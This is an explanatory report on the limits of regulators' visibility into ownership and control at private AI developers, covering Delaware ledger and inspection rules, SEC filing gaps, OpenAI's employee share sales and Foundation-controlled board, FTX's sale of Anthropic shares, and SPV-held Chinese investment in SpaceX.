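# What regulators can see of ownership and control at private AI developers

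## How control of a private company is held and recorded

A private company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its founders, employees and investors buy or earn their shares under private contracts, and most of their dealings with one another are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, became some of the world's most valuable businesses while private. A government that regulates or buys from such a company may want to know who can decide what it does, and whether that has changed.

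Control here means the practical ability to decide what a company does, through votes, board appointments, vetoes or contracts. An internal shift in control is a change in who has that ability among founders, staff and existing investors, without a takeover by an outsider. The documents that would show such a shift belong to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law largely determines which ownership records they must keep and who may read them.

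### The cap table and the stock ledger

A capitalization table, or cap table, is a company's own list of who holds its shares, options and convertible securities (instruments, such as loans, that can turn into shares), and in what amounts. Finance staff or outside lawyers usually keep it, often as a spreadsheet, and use it to work out what each holder would own after the next funding round. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, tells small companies in *Ready to Raise CAPITAL* (2024) that investors will expect to see one. A cap table is a working document, and its contents may not be settled. According to a 2024 Delaware court opinion, Nurture Life, a private company, gave an investor one cap table in October 2023 and a different one later that month.

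The stock ledger is the legal record of a company's registered stockholders. Section 219 of Delaware's corporation statute says it must show each stockholder's name, address and number of shares, along with all issues and transfers of stock (Justia, *List of stockholders entitled to vote*, 2024). The company or its agent keeps the ledger, which may be electronic and spread across several databases (FindLaw, *Form of records*). The ledger is the only evidence of who may vote at a stockholders' meeting, in person or by proxy.

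The ledger shows only the registered holder, not the people who own or control the shares through that holder. If fifty people pool their money in a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership set up to hold a single investment, the ledger has one entry, in the SPV's name. The fifty may be the beneficial owners, meaning the people who enjoy or direct the rights in the shares, though the definition varies from law to law.

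Stockholders have two ways to see these records. Before each meeting, the company must list those entitled to vote, and any stockholder may examine the list for ten days for a purpose connected with the meeting. The list shows stockholders at only one point in time. Duane Morris's *“Stockholder List” and “Stock Ledger”* explains, citing a 2024 ruling, that Delaware law distinguishes the list from the ledger and requires only the ledger to include the history of transfers, which someone tracing a shift in control would need.

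A stockholder who wants to see the ledger itself can use section 220 of the same statute. According to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the stockholder must make a written demand under oath and have a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order the inspection. Directors have a separate right to inspect for purposes related to their position. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of other corporate records open to stockholders, but Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025) notes that a company resisting inspection of the ledger must still prove that the purpose is improper. Section 220 gives public authorities no right to inspect, so an agency that wants the ledger needs some other power, such as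 a subpoena, and a reason to use it.

The right can be slow to exercise, even for an insider. Thomas Keesling, a former consultant to World Class Health, became a stockholder in September 2025 and served a valid demand that November. The company had already warned that it expected a lawsuit to cost more than $300,000. Not until August 14, 2026 did Mitchell (2026), in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc.*, tell the company to produce its current stock ledger and cap table so that Keesling could value the shares.

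The company's main defence was that Keesling had signed away the right in a stock option agreement. Mitchell accepted that a stockholder can do this by contract, and rejected the defence only because Keesling had no lawyer, had not negotiated the clause and had not knowingly given up the right. *Bargaining Inequality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes start-ups that require employees to waive inspection rights to receive options. The backers of an SPV can be in a weaker position still, because they own part of the SPV and not of the company. If the SPV is a limited liability company, its members can waive their rights to inspect even the SPV's records, as the court held in the case summarised in Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC*.

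### Economic interest and voting power

A holder's economic interest is its share of the company's profits and sale value. Its voting power is the share of votes it can cast on a given matter, such as electing directors. The two can differ when a company issues classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share.

Larkfield, an invented company, has 100 shares of equal value. Ninety are Class A shares with one vote each, and ten are Class B shares with ten votes each. The founder holds all the Class B shares.

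| Holder | Shares | Share of value | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 Class B | 10% | 100 | 52.6% |
| Investment fund | 40 Class A | 40% | 40 | 21.1% |
| Employees | 30 Class A | 30% | 30 | 15.8% |
| SPV | 20 Class A | 20% | 20 | 10.5% |

Larkfield's founder owns a tenth of the company and can outvote everyone else combined, but could lose that majority by selling a small stake. Companies with high-vote stock commonly provide that a high-vote share becomes an ordinary one when its holder sells it. If Larkfield has such a rule and the founder sells a single share, worth one per cent of the company, the founder keeps 90 votes out of a new total of 181, or 49.7%, and nobody has a majority.

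### How control moves without a takeover

The sale of that one share is an example of the first of several routes by which control can change:

- A secondary sale is a sale of existing shares by a current holder, as opposed to an issue of new shares by the company. It can move a majority outright: in April 2020 Viking acquired most of the stock of Trux, a private company, from four holders, and the Delaware Courts' *Gower v. Trux, Inc. et al* (2026) shows the parties still litigating six years later over a private agreement that restricted transfers.
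- A tender offer is an organised offer to buy shares from many holders at once, at a set price and for a limited time. If Larkfield itself bought and cancelled all the employees' shares, the founder's share of the votes would rise from 52.6% to 62.5% without the founder buying anything.
- A proxy is authority given by a shareholder to someone else to vote the shares. Larkfield's founder could hand the fund 100 votes this way, and the ledger would still list the founder as the holder.
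- A side letter is a private agreement giving one investor rights that the main investment documents do not give to all, such as a board seat or a veto over new borrowing. No share moves.
- A new share class can carry as many votes as the company's charter allows. One new Larkfield share with 200 votes would outweigh the other 190 votes put together.
- Conversion of non-voting shares gives votes to an investor who previously had none. The investor's economic interest can stay exactly the same while every other holder's voting power shrinks.

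Much of a start-up's governance is set out in contracts. *Stealth Governance*, a 2022 law review article, raises concerns about the use of shareholder agreements at venture-backed companies. It describes these agreements as largely a private-company practice, which lawyers have analysed through contract law more than corporate law. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation statute now expressly permits a corporation to make governance agreements with its stockholders. Stockholders may ask to inspect those agreements, but the public may not.

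### What securities law leaves unreported

A US company that sells shares must register the sale with the SEC unless an exemption applies. Private companies often use the exemptions in Regulation D, and those that do must file a short public notice, Form D. The deadline is 15 days after the first investor becomes irrevocably committed to invest, according to the SEC's *Filing and Amending a Form D Notice* (2017).

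Form D contains the company's name and address, its industry, the exemption it claims, the size of the offering, the amount sold and the number of investors. It also lists executive officers, directors and promoters (roughly, the people who founded or organised the business). It does not include a shareholder list, a breakdown of votes or the text of any side letter. The company may decline to give even a range for its revenue.

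Until the SEC revised Form D in 2008, a company had to name anyone who owned 10% or more of a class of its equity. The SEC's *Electronic Filing and Revision of Form D* (2008) gives three reasons for dropping this requirement: investors could get the information from the company if it mattered, the regulator could meet the form's purposes without it, and private companies had raised privacy concerns. The SEC expected the remaining names to still cover all of a company's "principal policymakers". That expectation is reasonable where the people in charge hold office, but it fails for a fund that holds a veto or the founder's proxy and has nobody on the board.

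Form D also tracks changes poorly. A company does not have to amend it for anything that happens after the offering ends. Nor does it have to amend the form just because the number of investors has grown, as long as no more than 35 of them are non-accredited, meaning that they fall outside the SEC's tests of wealth, income or expertise. The company does not have to file a Form D when one holder sells to another, because that sale is not an offering by the company. And a company does not lose its exemption for missing the filing deadline, as the SEC staff confirm in answers reprinted in Dunshee's *Form D* (2026).

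A private company can, however, become subject to public reporting as it grows. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to register a class of shares once it has more than $10 million in total assets and enough holders of record. The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) gives the holder threshold as either 2,000 persons, or 500 who are not accredited investors. Any large AI developer exceeds the asset threshold, so whether it must register depends on the number of holders.

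The counting rules keep the number of holders of record low. Under the federal regulation in the eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, a corporation, partnership or trust on the company's books generally counts as one person, however many people invest through it. The company may also leave out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan in a sale exempt from registration. A company with 1,000 outside investors, 40 of them SPVs with 100 backers each, and 5,000 employees with plan shares would therefore count 1,000 holders, although about 10,000 people have a stake in it. Cooley GO's *What is the 500 stockholder rule*, a law firm's guide for start-ups, presents these exclusions as a relief for late-stage private companies.

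If a company knows, or has reason to know, that holders are using a form of ownership primarily to get around section 12(g), it must count the beneficial owners instead of the holders of record. The employee exclusion lasts only while the original recipient keeps the shares, as the law firm AHBL explains, so an employee who sells to an outsider usually turns an uncounted holder into a counted one. That gives a company a reason to steer employee sales towards a few large buyers, which would keep it below the registration threshold but concentrate the votes.

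Registration would let outsiders see more. A registered company must publicly report certain events, often within four business days, including changes in control, unregistered share sales and material changes to shareholders' rights. Shareholders have duties too, the best known being the report an investor must file on passing 5% of a public company's voting stock. That duty applies only if the class of stock is registered, so an investor in a company with no registered class can acquire even a majority of the voting stock without filing that report with the SEC. Merger filings, foreign-investment filings and the Corporate Transparency Act are separate regimes with their own triggers.

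### What a Delaware charter contains

The only public ownership document of a private Delaware company is its certificate of incorporation, or charter, which is on file with the state and which anyone can order. It sets out the classes of stock, the number of shares the company may issue in each, and the rights attached to them, including votes per share, conversion terms and any class's right to elect particular directors. Larkfield's charter, for example, shows that Class B shares carry ten votes each and become ordinary shares when sold.

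The charter does not identify the shareholders or show how many of the permitted shares the company has issued, so a reader cannot use it to calculate anyone's voting power. Establishing who owns a company can require both the charter and the company's internal records, as a Delaware court case illustrates. The stock ledger of a company called Hybrid listed a man named Pogue as an owner. But the charter allowed only 1,500 shares, and internal records established that Hybrid's principal, Thomas Lull, already held all of them, so Pogue's stock was void.

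Of the six routes above, only creating a new share class normally requires a new filing with the state, and that filing describes the shares but not who will receive them. A conversion may follow terms that have been in the charter for years, with no public notice when it happens. Secondary sales, tender offers, proxies and side letters can all take place without a change to the charter.

### Why a regulator would want to know

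Some regulators already check who owns the firms they supervise. IARD's *Schedule A*, part of the filing system for investment advisers, requires an adviser organised as a corporation to list its direct owners of 5% or more of a class of voting securities when it applies for registration, unless it is a public reporting company. The adviser amends the list on a separate schedule. When the SEC proposed dropping 10% owners from Form D, four commenters objected, arguing in part that state regulators used the names to find people who were legally disqualified from selling securities or had an enforcement history.

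An agency that must approve or vet a company's controllers needs to learn when they change. That requires a reporting trigger, an event that obliges someone to tell the agency. Without one, an agency that had vetted Larkfield's founder as majority holder would have no reason to look again after the founder sold one share and lost the majority.

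## OpenAI's employee share sales, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares. Those shares do not trade on an exchange, so employees who want cash generally wait for the company to arrange a sale. It arranged at least four sales between February 2024 and August 2026. In the two largest, current and former employees sold about $13.6 billion of shares. Most public information about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

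### How the tender offers worked

The best-documented offer to OpenAI's staff came from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, at the end of 2024. Goldman (2024) reported the offer's terms in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, citing a source with knowledge of the matter.

SoftBank offered $210 a share, which matched the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round that October. Staff could accept that price or keep their shares. OpenAI does not always reuse the price of its last round. Victor and Woo report in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* that the company negotiated with investors for months over an earlier sale, at a valuation of about $27 billion. The October 2025 sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion, up from $300 billion in a SoftBank-led round earlier that year.

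The SoftBank offer was open to current and former employees who had received restricted stock units (promises of shares that an employee earns over time) more than two years earlier. About 400 people qualified, at a time when OpenAI employed more than 2,000. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested (fully earned) stock and had until December 24 to decide.

SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock, but $2 billion worth was eligible for sale. In case sellers offered more than SoftBank would buy, OpenAI had a rationing rule that favoured current employees over former ones.

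The company also has a say in who may buy. A 2023 company agreement for Aestas, a shell company linked to OpenAI, barred any transfer that would force the company to register its interests under federal securities law. A buyer also had to take on the seller's obligations and accept the rest of the agreement, and so came under the same restrictions as the seller. A buyer could still negotiate extra rights in a side letter.

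The sales did not require a Form D because the sellers were employees. Any buyer that passed 5% of the voting stock would not have had to report it because OpenAI's shares were unregistered.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC confidential paperwork for a public share offering, a step towards registration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The SEC's staff can read a confidential filing, but the public cannot. OpenAI said it had not decided on timing, partly because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company".

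### What the staff sold

| Sale | Buyer | Amount | Valuation | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Investors led by Thrive Capital | – | $86 billion | – |
| December 2024 | SoftBank | Up to $1.6 billion | $157 billion | Up to 1.0% |
| October 2025 | Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and possibly others | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |

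The last column is the amount sold divided by the valuation. The dates are those of the reports, except for December 2024, when the offer was still open.

OpenAI originally planned the first of these sales for 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). OpenAI and Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, declined to comment.

The October 2025 sale was much larger. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025) names five buyers, citing one person familiar with the transaction. The list may be incomplete, because Bloomberg wrote that the investors "included" these five. One of them, MGX, is based in Abu Dhabi, so its purchases could be subject to foreign-investment review.

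According to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025), OpenAI first aimed for a $6 billion share sale and then authorised up to $10.3 billion, of which staff sold about two-thirds. More than 600 people took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Those 75 would account for about $2.25 billion, or a third of the sale, and the other sellers averaged at most about $8 million each.

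Some of those who reached the cap put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable investment accounts. These gifts also put the shares in a new holder's name, without a sale.

OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 was probably $500 billion, the figure that reports from the time of the sale agree on. Business Today's *OpenAI employees cash out billions as AI boom creates new tech millionaires* (2026) puts it at around $400 billion, which would make the sale about 1.7% of the company.

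In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, which slightly raised every remaining holder's percentage stake. The price was roughly the same as in its latest funding round, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

### OpenAI's power over who may sell

Employees need OpenAI's permission to sell their shares, even when the shares are most of their wealth. Before 2024, OpenAI's rules made it harder for former employees to take part in tender offers and penalised those who had joined competitors. After criticism, the company told staff in June 2024 that current and former employees would be able to take part equally.

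The SoftBank offer six months later fell short of that. As Goldman reported, every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, regardless of demand. Former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each. If everyone had sold as much as they could, former employees would have borne the whole $400 million shortfall.

The new rules appeared to let some prominent competitors take part in the SoftBank offer. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, seemed to meet its criteria. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its staff were participating.

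Eligibility rules affect who stays on the stock ledger, because a company that excludes a former employee from a sale keeps that person as a shareholder. The rules also give the company leverage over holders who hope to sell later and may hesitate to criticise management or vote against it. Goldman's account does not establish that OpenAI used its rules to influence votes, but the rules gave OpenAI the means to reward or punish individual holders.

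OpenAI tripled the cap on each employee's share sales from $10 million to $30 million in 2025 because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The higher cap let the largest employee holders sell more.

### Whether repeated sales could add up

If a single buyer had bought all the shares sold in October 2025, it would have gained 1.3% of OpenAI. If the five named buyers had split them equally, each would have gained about 0.26%. Neither stake would give an investor much influence at a company with larger shareholders.

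The same investors have bought in more than one sale. Thrive led the February 2024 purchase and bought again in October 2025. SoftBank could have acquired up to 1.0% in the 2024 offer and up to another 1.3% in October 2025, for a maximum of about 2.3% from the two sales, before allowing for any new shares that OpenAI issued in between. Even a buyer that took every share on offer would need eight sales of the October 2025 size to gain ten percentage points.

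Investors can build a stake faster through funding rounds than by buying employees' shares. SoftBank reportedly put $500 million into the October 2024 round, then led the 2025 round at a $300 billion valuation. Its total holding would include both the shares it bought from OpenAI and those it bought from staff, but the amount it bought from staff in October 2025 is not public.

OpenAI's charter restricts who may own shares but does not name the shareholders. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the charter authorises 17.87 billion shares of common stock and about 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series. An outsider would also need to know about any proxies or side letters before concluding that a small stake carried little influence.

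The number of buyers also affects how close OpenAI comes to the holder-of-record limit for registration. In October 2025 more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares to a group of buyers, and reporters named only five of them. A small group would have helped OpenAI stay below the limit, although few investors could have supplied that much money anyway.

### Who chooses the board

Even a large block of shares gives little control if its holder cannot choose directors. OpenAI's shareholders could not choose directors before October 28, 2025, and have only limited power over them now.

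Until that date, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company under a nonprofit, which was responsible for managing it. In the earlier sale at $27 billion, staff sold what Victor and Woo call profit units, essentially rights to future OpenAI profits. The 2024 and October 2025 sales also took place under the old structure. OpenAI has not published the voting terms of the interests sold, so they may have carried votes on some matters, but the nonprofit kept control of the business.

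The restructuring turned the limited liability company into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors while the Foundation holds those shares. The board can also remove directors. Delaware's attorney general secured the same commitment on appointments, according to Delaware News (2025).

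Other shareholders have some power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and advocates who had opposed the original plan, cites a charter provision that lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote but bars those other than the Foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The removal vote may explain a clause in the California memorandum. OpenAI needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that can vote on the election of directors, except when it authorises more Class B common stock or issues it in an acquisition. That exception implies that Class B holders have some vote on directors, even though the Foundation alone appoints them. The memorandum does not confirm this explanation or identify the class of stock that employees hold.

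Some arithmetic shows how hard removal would be. After the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the equity and Microsoft roughly 27%, the latter figure from the San Mateo Daily Journal. Everyone else therefore held about 47%. Suppose that each share carries one vote and that voting power matches these percentages, which the published figures do not confirm:

- If the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need 66.7% of all votes out of the 74% they held. Nine-tenths of their shares would have to back it.
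- If Microsoft opposed it as well, the removal would fail, because the remaining holders would have only 47%.
- The Foundation could block a removal with the support of holders of a little over 7% of the shares.

The 1.3% sold in October 2025 could change the result of such a vote only if it was already very close. An ally of the Foundation that held no shares would need to buy all the shares in six sales of that size to be sure of blocking a removal. New share issues could dilute the Foundation's 26% and make it easier to outvote. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which takes effect if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

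Investors who won a vote to remove a director could not fill the empty seat, because the Foundation would appoint the replacement. They could still use the threat of removal to pressure directors, and *Not For Private Gain* argues that any such power weakens the Foundation's control.

The restructuring may have changed investors' rights more than the share sale 26 days earlier did. If the interests that investors bought in that sale became voting shares, their holders gained a say in removing directors without buying anything more. Reports of the sale would not have revealed that change, which depended on the new charter.

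### Control through the Foundation

Control of OpenAI depends more on who sits on the Foundation's board than on who buys employee shares. When OpenAI restructured, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The California memorandum required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board.

Not For Private Gain warns that if directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would mean little. The power could then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Elon Musk.

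The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of an AI model. Shareholders do not appoint its members. It is less certain how strong that power is in practice. In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) says that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

The California memorandum gives a public authority some warning of changes in control. The Foundation must give the state's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

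- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce the rights of Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available for quarterly meetings with the attorney general's office, where officials can ask about ownership.

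Few private companies have a reporting trigger like this one, but it applies only when the Foundation is asked for its consent. Employee share sales are not on the memorandum's list of actions that need the Foundation's approval, and the memorandum does not define a change of control. An investor could therefore build a substantial minority stake through several tender offers without the attorney general receiving a notice.

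The Foundation's board could also decide to give up its Class N shares, and with them its sole right to appoint directors. The notice requirement does not specifically mention that decision. The decision would probably count as consent to a change of control, but the attorney general would have a firmer claim to advance notice if the memorandum listed it.

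## Resales that court records exposed: FTX's Anthropic stake and Chinese money in SpaceX

OpenAI arranged its employees' share sales and had a say in who bought. Investors also resell private shares to one another, often through funds that pool other people's money, and outsiders seldom learn who the buyers are. Court records made two such cases public. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold almost 8% of Anthropic, and funds with backers in China bought shares in SpaceX.

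### FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and went bankrupt in November 2022. It still held about 7.8% of Anthropic when a judge allowed it to sell its shares in February 2024, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic*.

FTX sold its Anthropic stake in two rounds. In March 2024 it agreed to sell 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi, took 16.6 million shares for $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, which has ties to the Abu Dhabi government, and reports that funds managed by Fidelity were paying more than $44 million.

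FTX then sold its last 15 million shares for about $452 million, or roughly $30 each. The largest buyer was G Squared, a venture capital manager, which bought 4.5 million shares, according to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two rounds together raised about $1.34 billion. If FTX's stake was still 7.8% when it sold, ATIC's purchase alone came to about 2.9% of Anthropic.

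CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*, relaying another outlet's report, describes the shares as non-voting Class B stock. The sale therefore apparently transferred a large economic interest without shifting any voting power. The article also says that Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, had the right to vet buyers and told the bankers not to sell to Saudi Arabia. That right was also a form of control, and a list of shareholders would not have revealed it.

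The buyers' names became public because FTX was bankrupt. The contract for the first round, Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), is marked confidential, and the buyers had signed confidentiality agreements. But Clifton Bay, the FTX affiliate that held the shares, had to notify the bankruptcy court within two business days of signing, and the sales depended on the court's approval. The contract appeared in the court file, with its signature pages, on the day it was dated.

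Courts supervise such sales to protect creditors, not to show who owns an AI developer. If FTX had been solvent, it could have sold the same shares privately, without a court filing or a Form D.

Even in this file, many buyers appear only under the name of a vehicle. The signatories include the Ford Foundation and six Fidelity funds, but also Anthropic Pine Road LLC, MW LSVC Anthropic LLC and two companies set up by Hiive, a marketplace for private shares. The signature pages do not show whose money those companies were investing. Each buyer declared that it was buying for its own account, but an SPV can truthfully declare this even when it invests entirely for other people. The second round's buyers included "Fund FG-BLU" and "Fund SCVC-PV-LXVI", according to BeInCrypto.

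### Chinese investors in SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was private until June 2026. By then it had combined with xAI, Musk's AI developer, so anyone who invested in SpaceX years ago and hasn't sold now has a stake in an AI business. SpaceX's share-offering document disclosed that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to use a data centre in Memphis, according to Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*.

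As a private company, SpaceX had a right of first refusal over its shares, meaning it could buy any shares a holder wanted to sell. It usually let only a few trusted intermediaries buy. One was Iqbaljit Kahlon, whose firm, Tomales Bay Capital, pooled investors' money in funds that bought SpaceX stock. Kahlon ran at least 23 such funds, according to *Appellee Pro Publica, Inc.'s Answering Brief* (2026), which the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica filed while seeking access to court records.

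The records come from a lawsuit over a $50 million investment. The trial judge, Laster (2025), recounts the history in *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* In November 2021 Kahlon was raising money to buy $528 million of SpaceX shares from another investor. Leo Group, a Chinese manufacturing and marketing company listed in Shenzhen, joined one of the funds through a Hong Kong subsidiary. A side letter allowed Leo to make the announcement its stock exchange required and to name SpaceX in it.

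Leo made the announcement on November 16, and the Chinese press covered it widely. Three days later SpaceX's head of government affairs came across the coverage. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, told Kahlon that the fund could not buy shares while Leo remained in it. Within days Kahlon expelled Leo and returned its money.

Leo sued over the expulsion, alleging breach of contract and fiduciary duty. The court papers that ProPublica reported on in March 2025 did not allege that Chinese investment in SpaceX was illegal. Laster ruled for Kahlon on every claim but one. On that claim, Laster found that Kahlon had not been candid with Leo and awarded Leo $1. Both sides appealed.

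Kahlon testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because it was a defence contractor, but found them "acceptable" if they invested through entities in places such as the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong. Johnsen testified that SpaceX had no formal policy, but that he asked fund managers to "stay away from" Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean owners, who could make government contracts harder to win. In the public part of his deposition, nobody asked whether investing through an offshore entity made a Chinese investor acceptable.

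The evidence for an offshore exception is therefore mainly Kahlon's word. Laster found that Kahlon believed in the exception, which does not establish that SpaceX had one. Laster later wrote of having "a negative impression of Kahlon's credibility".

There is stronger evidence that SpaceX did not always know who its indirect investors were. Johnsen testified that the company was "not always" aware of their identities, and that he did not always ask. Laster found that Kahlon did not usually name the funds' investors to SpaceX, and that SpaceX did not require him to. Kahlon did send SpaceX a list of one fund's investors on November 24, 2021, after Leo had gone.

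Some Chinese investors may have held SpaceX shares directly. In testimony that ProPublica reported in October 2025, Kahlon said that some were "directly on the cap table". SpaceX would have had those holders' names in its records, although some might have been the names of offshore companies. Kahlon did not identify the investors or say how much they owned.

The investor lists for Kahlon's funds stayed sealed for another eight months. Kahlon argued that the names were central to the firm's competitive advantage, but the trial court found no concrete harm in releasing them. On June 4, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court settled the matter in ProPublica's favour in *Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P. v. Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited*.

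The list that ProPublica then obtained includes at least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each from 2018 to 2021. Even $40 million would have bought only about 0.12% of SpaceX at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. A lawyer for Tomales Bay said that most, if not all, of the listed investors were not citizens of any foreign adversary, and that some merely had mailing addresses in Russia or China.

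The list also includes HAL9001 Partners Fund I, a Delaware company that invested about $10 million in 2020, but ProPublica could not establish who provided the money. In a February 2026 letter to the defence secretary, US senators Warren and Kim describe how offshore entities invest through American funds and leave no trace of Chinese money in public records.

The disclosure came about largely by chance. FTX had to name its buyers before the sale could close, but the names of Kahlon's investors came out five years or more after they invested. If Leo had quietly accepted its refund, or if ProPublica had not gone to court, the list would probably still be private. Even a trial did not recover everything, because Kahlon had used messaging services that automatically deleted messages.

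### From the ledger to the person who gains

An SPV's single entry on the ledger can have several more layers behind it, because one SPV can invest in another. The bottom layer may be a forward contract, which is an agreement to hand over shares, or their value, at a later date for a price fixed now.

Larkfield, the invented company, lists an SPV called North on its ledger as the holder of 20 shares. A second vehicle, South, owns a quarter of North, equivalent to five shares. Ana owns a fifth of South, equivalent to one share. Under a forward contract, Ben pays Ana $100 today, and she will give him whatever she receives for that share once Larkfield goes public.

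| Who | What they hold | Votes at Larkfield | Next name they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | The stock ledger | – | North |
| North's manager | 20 Larkfield shares, through North | Casts all 20 | South |
| South's manager | A quarter of North, through South | Usually none | Ana |
| Ana | A fifth of South | None | Ben |
| Ben | A forward contract | None | – |

If the share rises to $300, Ben makes the profit, less any fees. Ana already has her $100 and no longer gains or loses from the share price. But South's records still list her as the investor, and Larkfield doesn't know about either of them. To find Ben, an investigator would have to obtain the ledger, then North's records, then South's, and finally Ana's contract, which she and Ben may be the only ones to have. Whether vehicles like North and South must report their owners to the government depends on the Corporate Transparency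 Act.

Leo's investment would have been just as indirect. Kahlon planned to buy the SpaceX shares through a vehicle that combined the money of two funds, and SpaceX's ledger would have listed that vehicle. Leo, a company with public shareholders in China, owned part of one of the funds through its Hong Kong subsidiary.

Each layer can also charge fees. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance staff, warns that a stack of SPVs with fees at every level often starts to look like a scam. Kahlon's fund charged most investors 2% a year plus 20% of the profit. If North and South each took 20% of the profit, investors would keep $64 of every $100 in profit, before annual charges.

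A forward contract can instead sit at the top of the chain, when an employee who is forbidden to sell promises an SPV the proceeds of their shares. The employee remains the shareholder on the company's ledger and keeps the votes, but the SPV's backers bear the gains and losses. The company has no easy way of finding out unless the employee tells it.

### What companies say about unauthorised sales

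OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned the public against such arrangements. OpenAI (2025) said in a July notice that nobody may transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to transfer it without consent is void. The notice lists forward contracts, digital tokens that represent an interest in the shares, and SPVs that own OpenAI equity. OpenAI said it would "vigorously enforce" the restrictions.

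Anthropic (2026) goes further in a notice first published that February. Any transfer of its stock, or of an interest in its stock, is void without board approval. The company says it does not permit SPVs to acquire its shares, and advises people to assume that any indirect investment they are offered is invalid.

By May 2026 the notice named eight firms as unauthorised, including the marketplaces Hiive and Forge Global. Both said they handle only transfers approved by the company whose shares are being sold. Sydecar, which administers SPVs, said each deal's organisers are responsible for getting consent, according to Quartz (2026). A later version of Anthropic's notice names only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, and warns that removal from the list does not imply approval.

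The ban on SPVs is hard to reconcile with the FTX sale. Four of the companies that agreed to buy Anthropic shares in March 2024 had "Anthropic" in their names, and Hiive had organised two of them. Anthropic does not explain in its notice how the ban applies to shares bought in that sale.

Transfer restrictions give a company power over its own ledger. It can refuse to register a buyer, who then cannot vote or inspect records as a stockholder. That power can be strong when a purchase still needs the company's agreement. In SpaceX's case, one phone call with Johnsen was enough to make Kahlon remove Leo.

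But SpaceX could act only because it had found out from the press. It would also have had less power after the purchase. Laster found that once a fund owned SpaceX shares, SpaceX had no legal ability to control sales of interests in the fund. It relied instead on choosing managers it trusted, but Kahlon, one of the most trusted, had admitted Leo without asking SpaceX.

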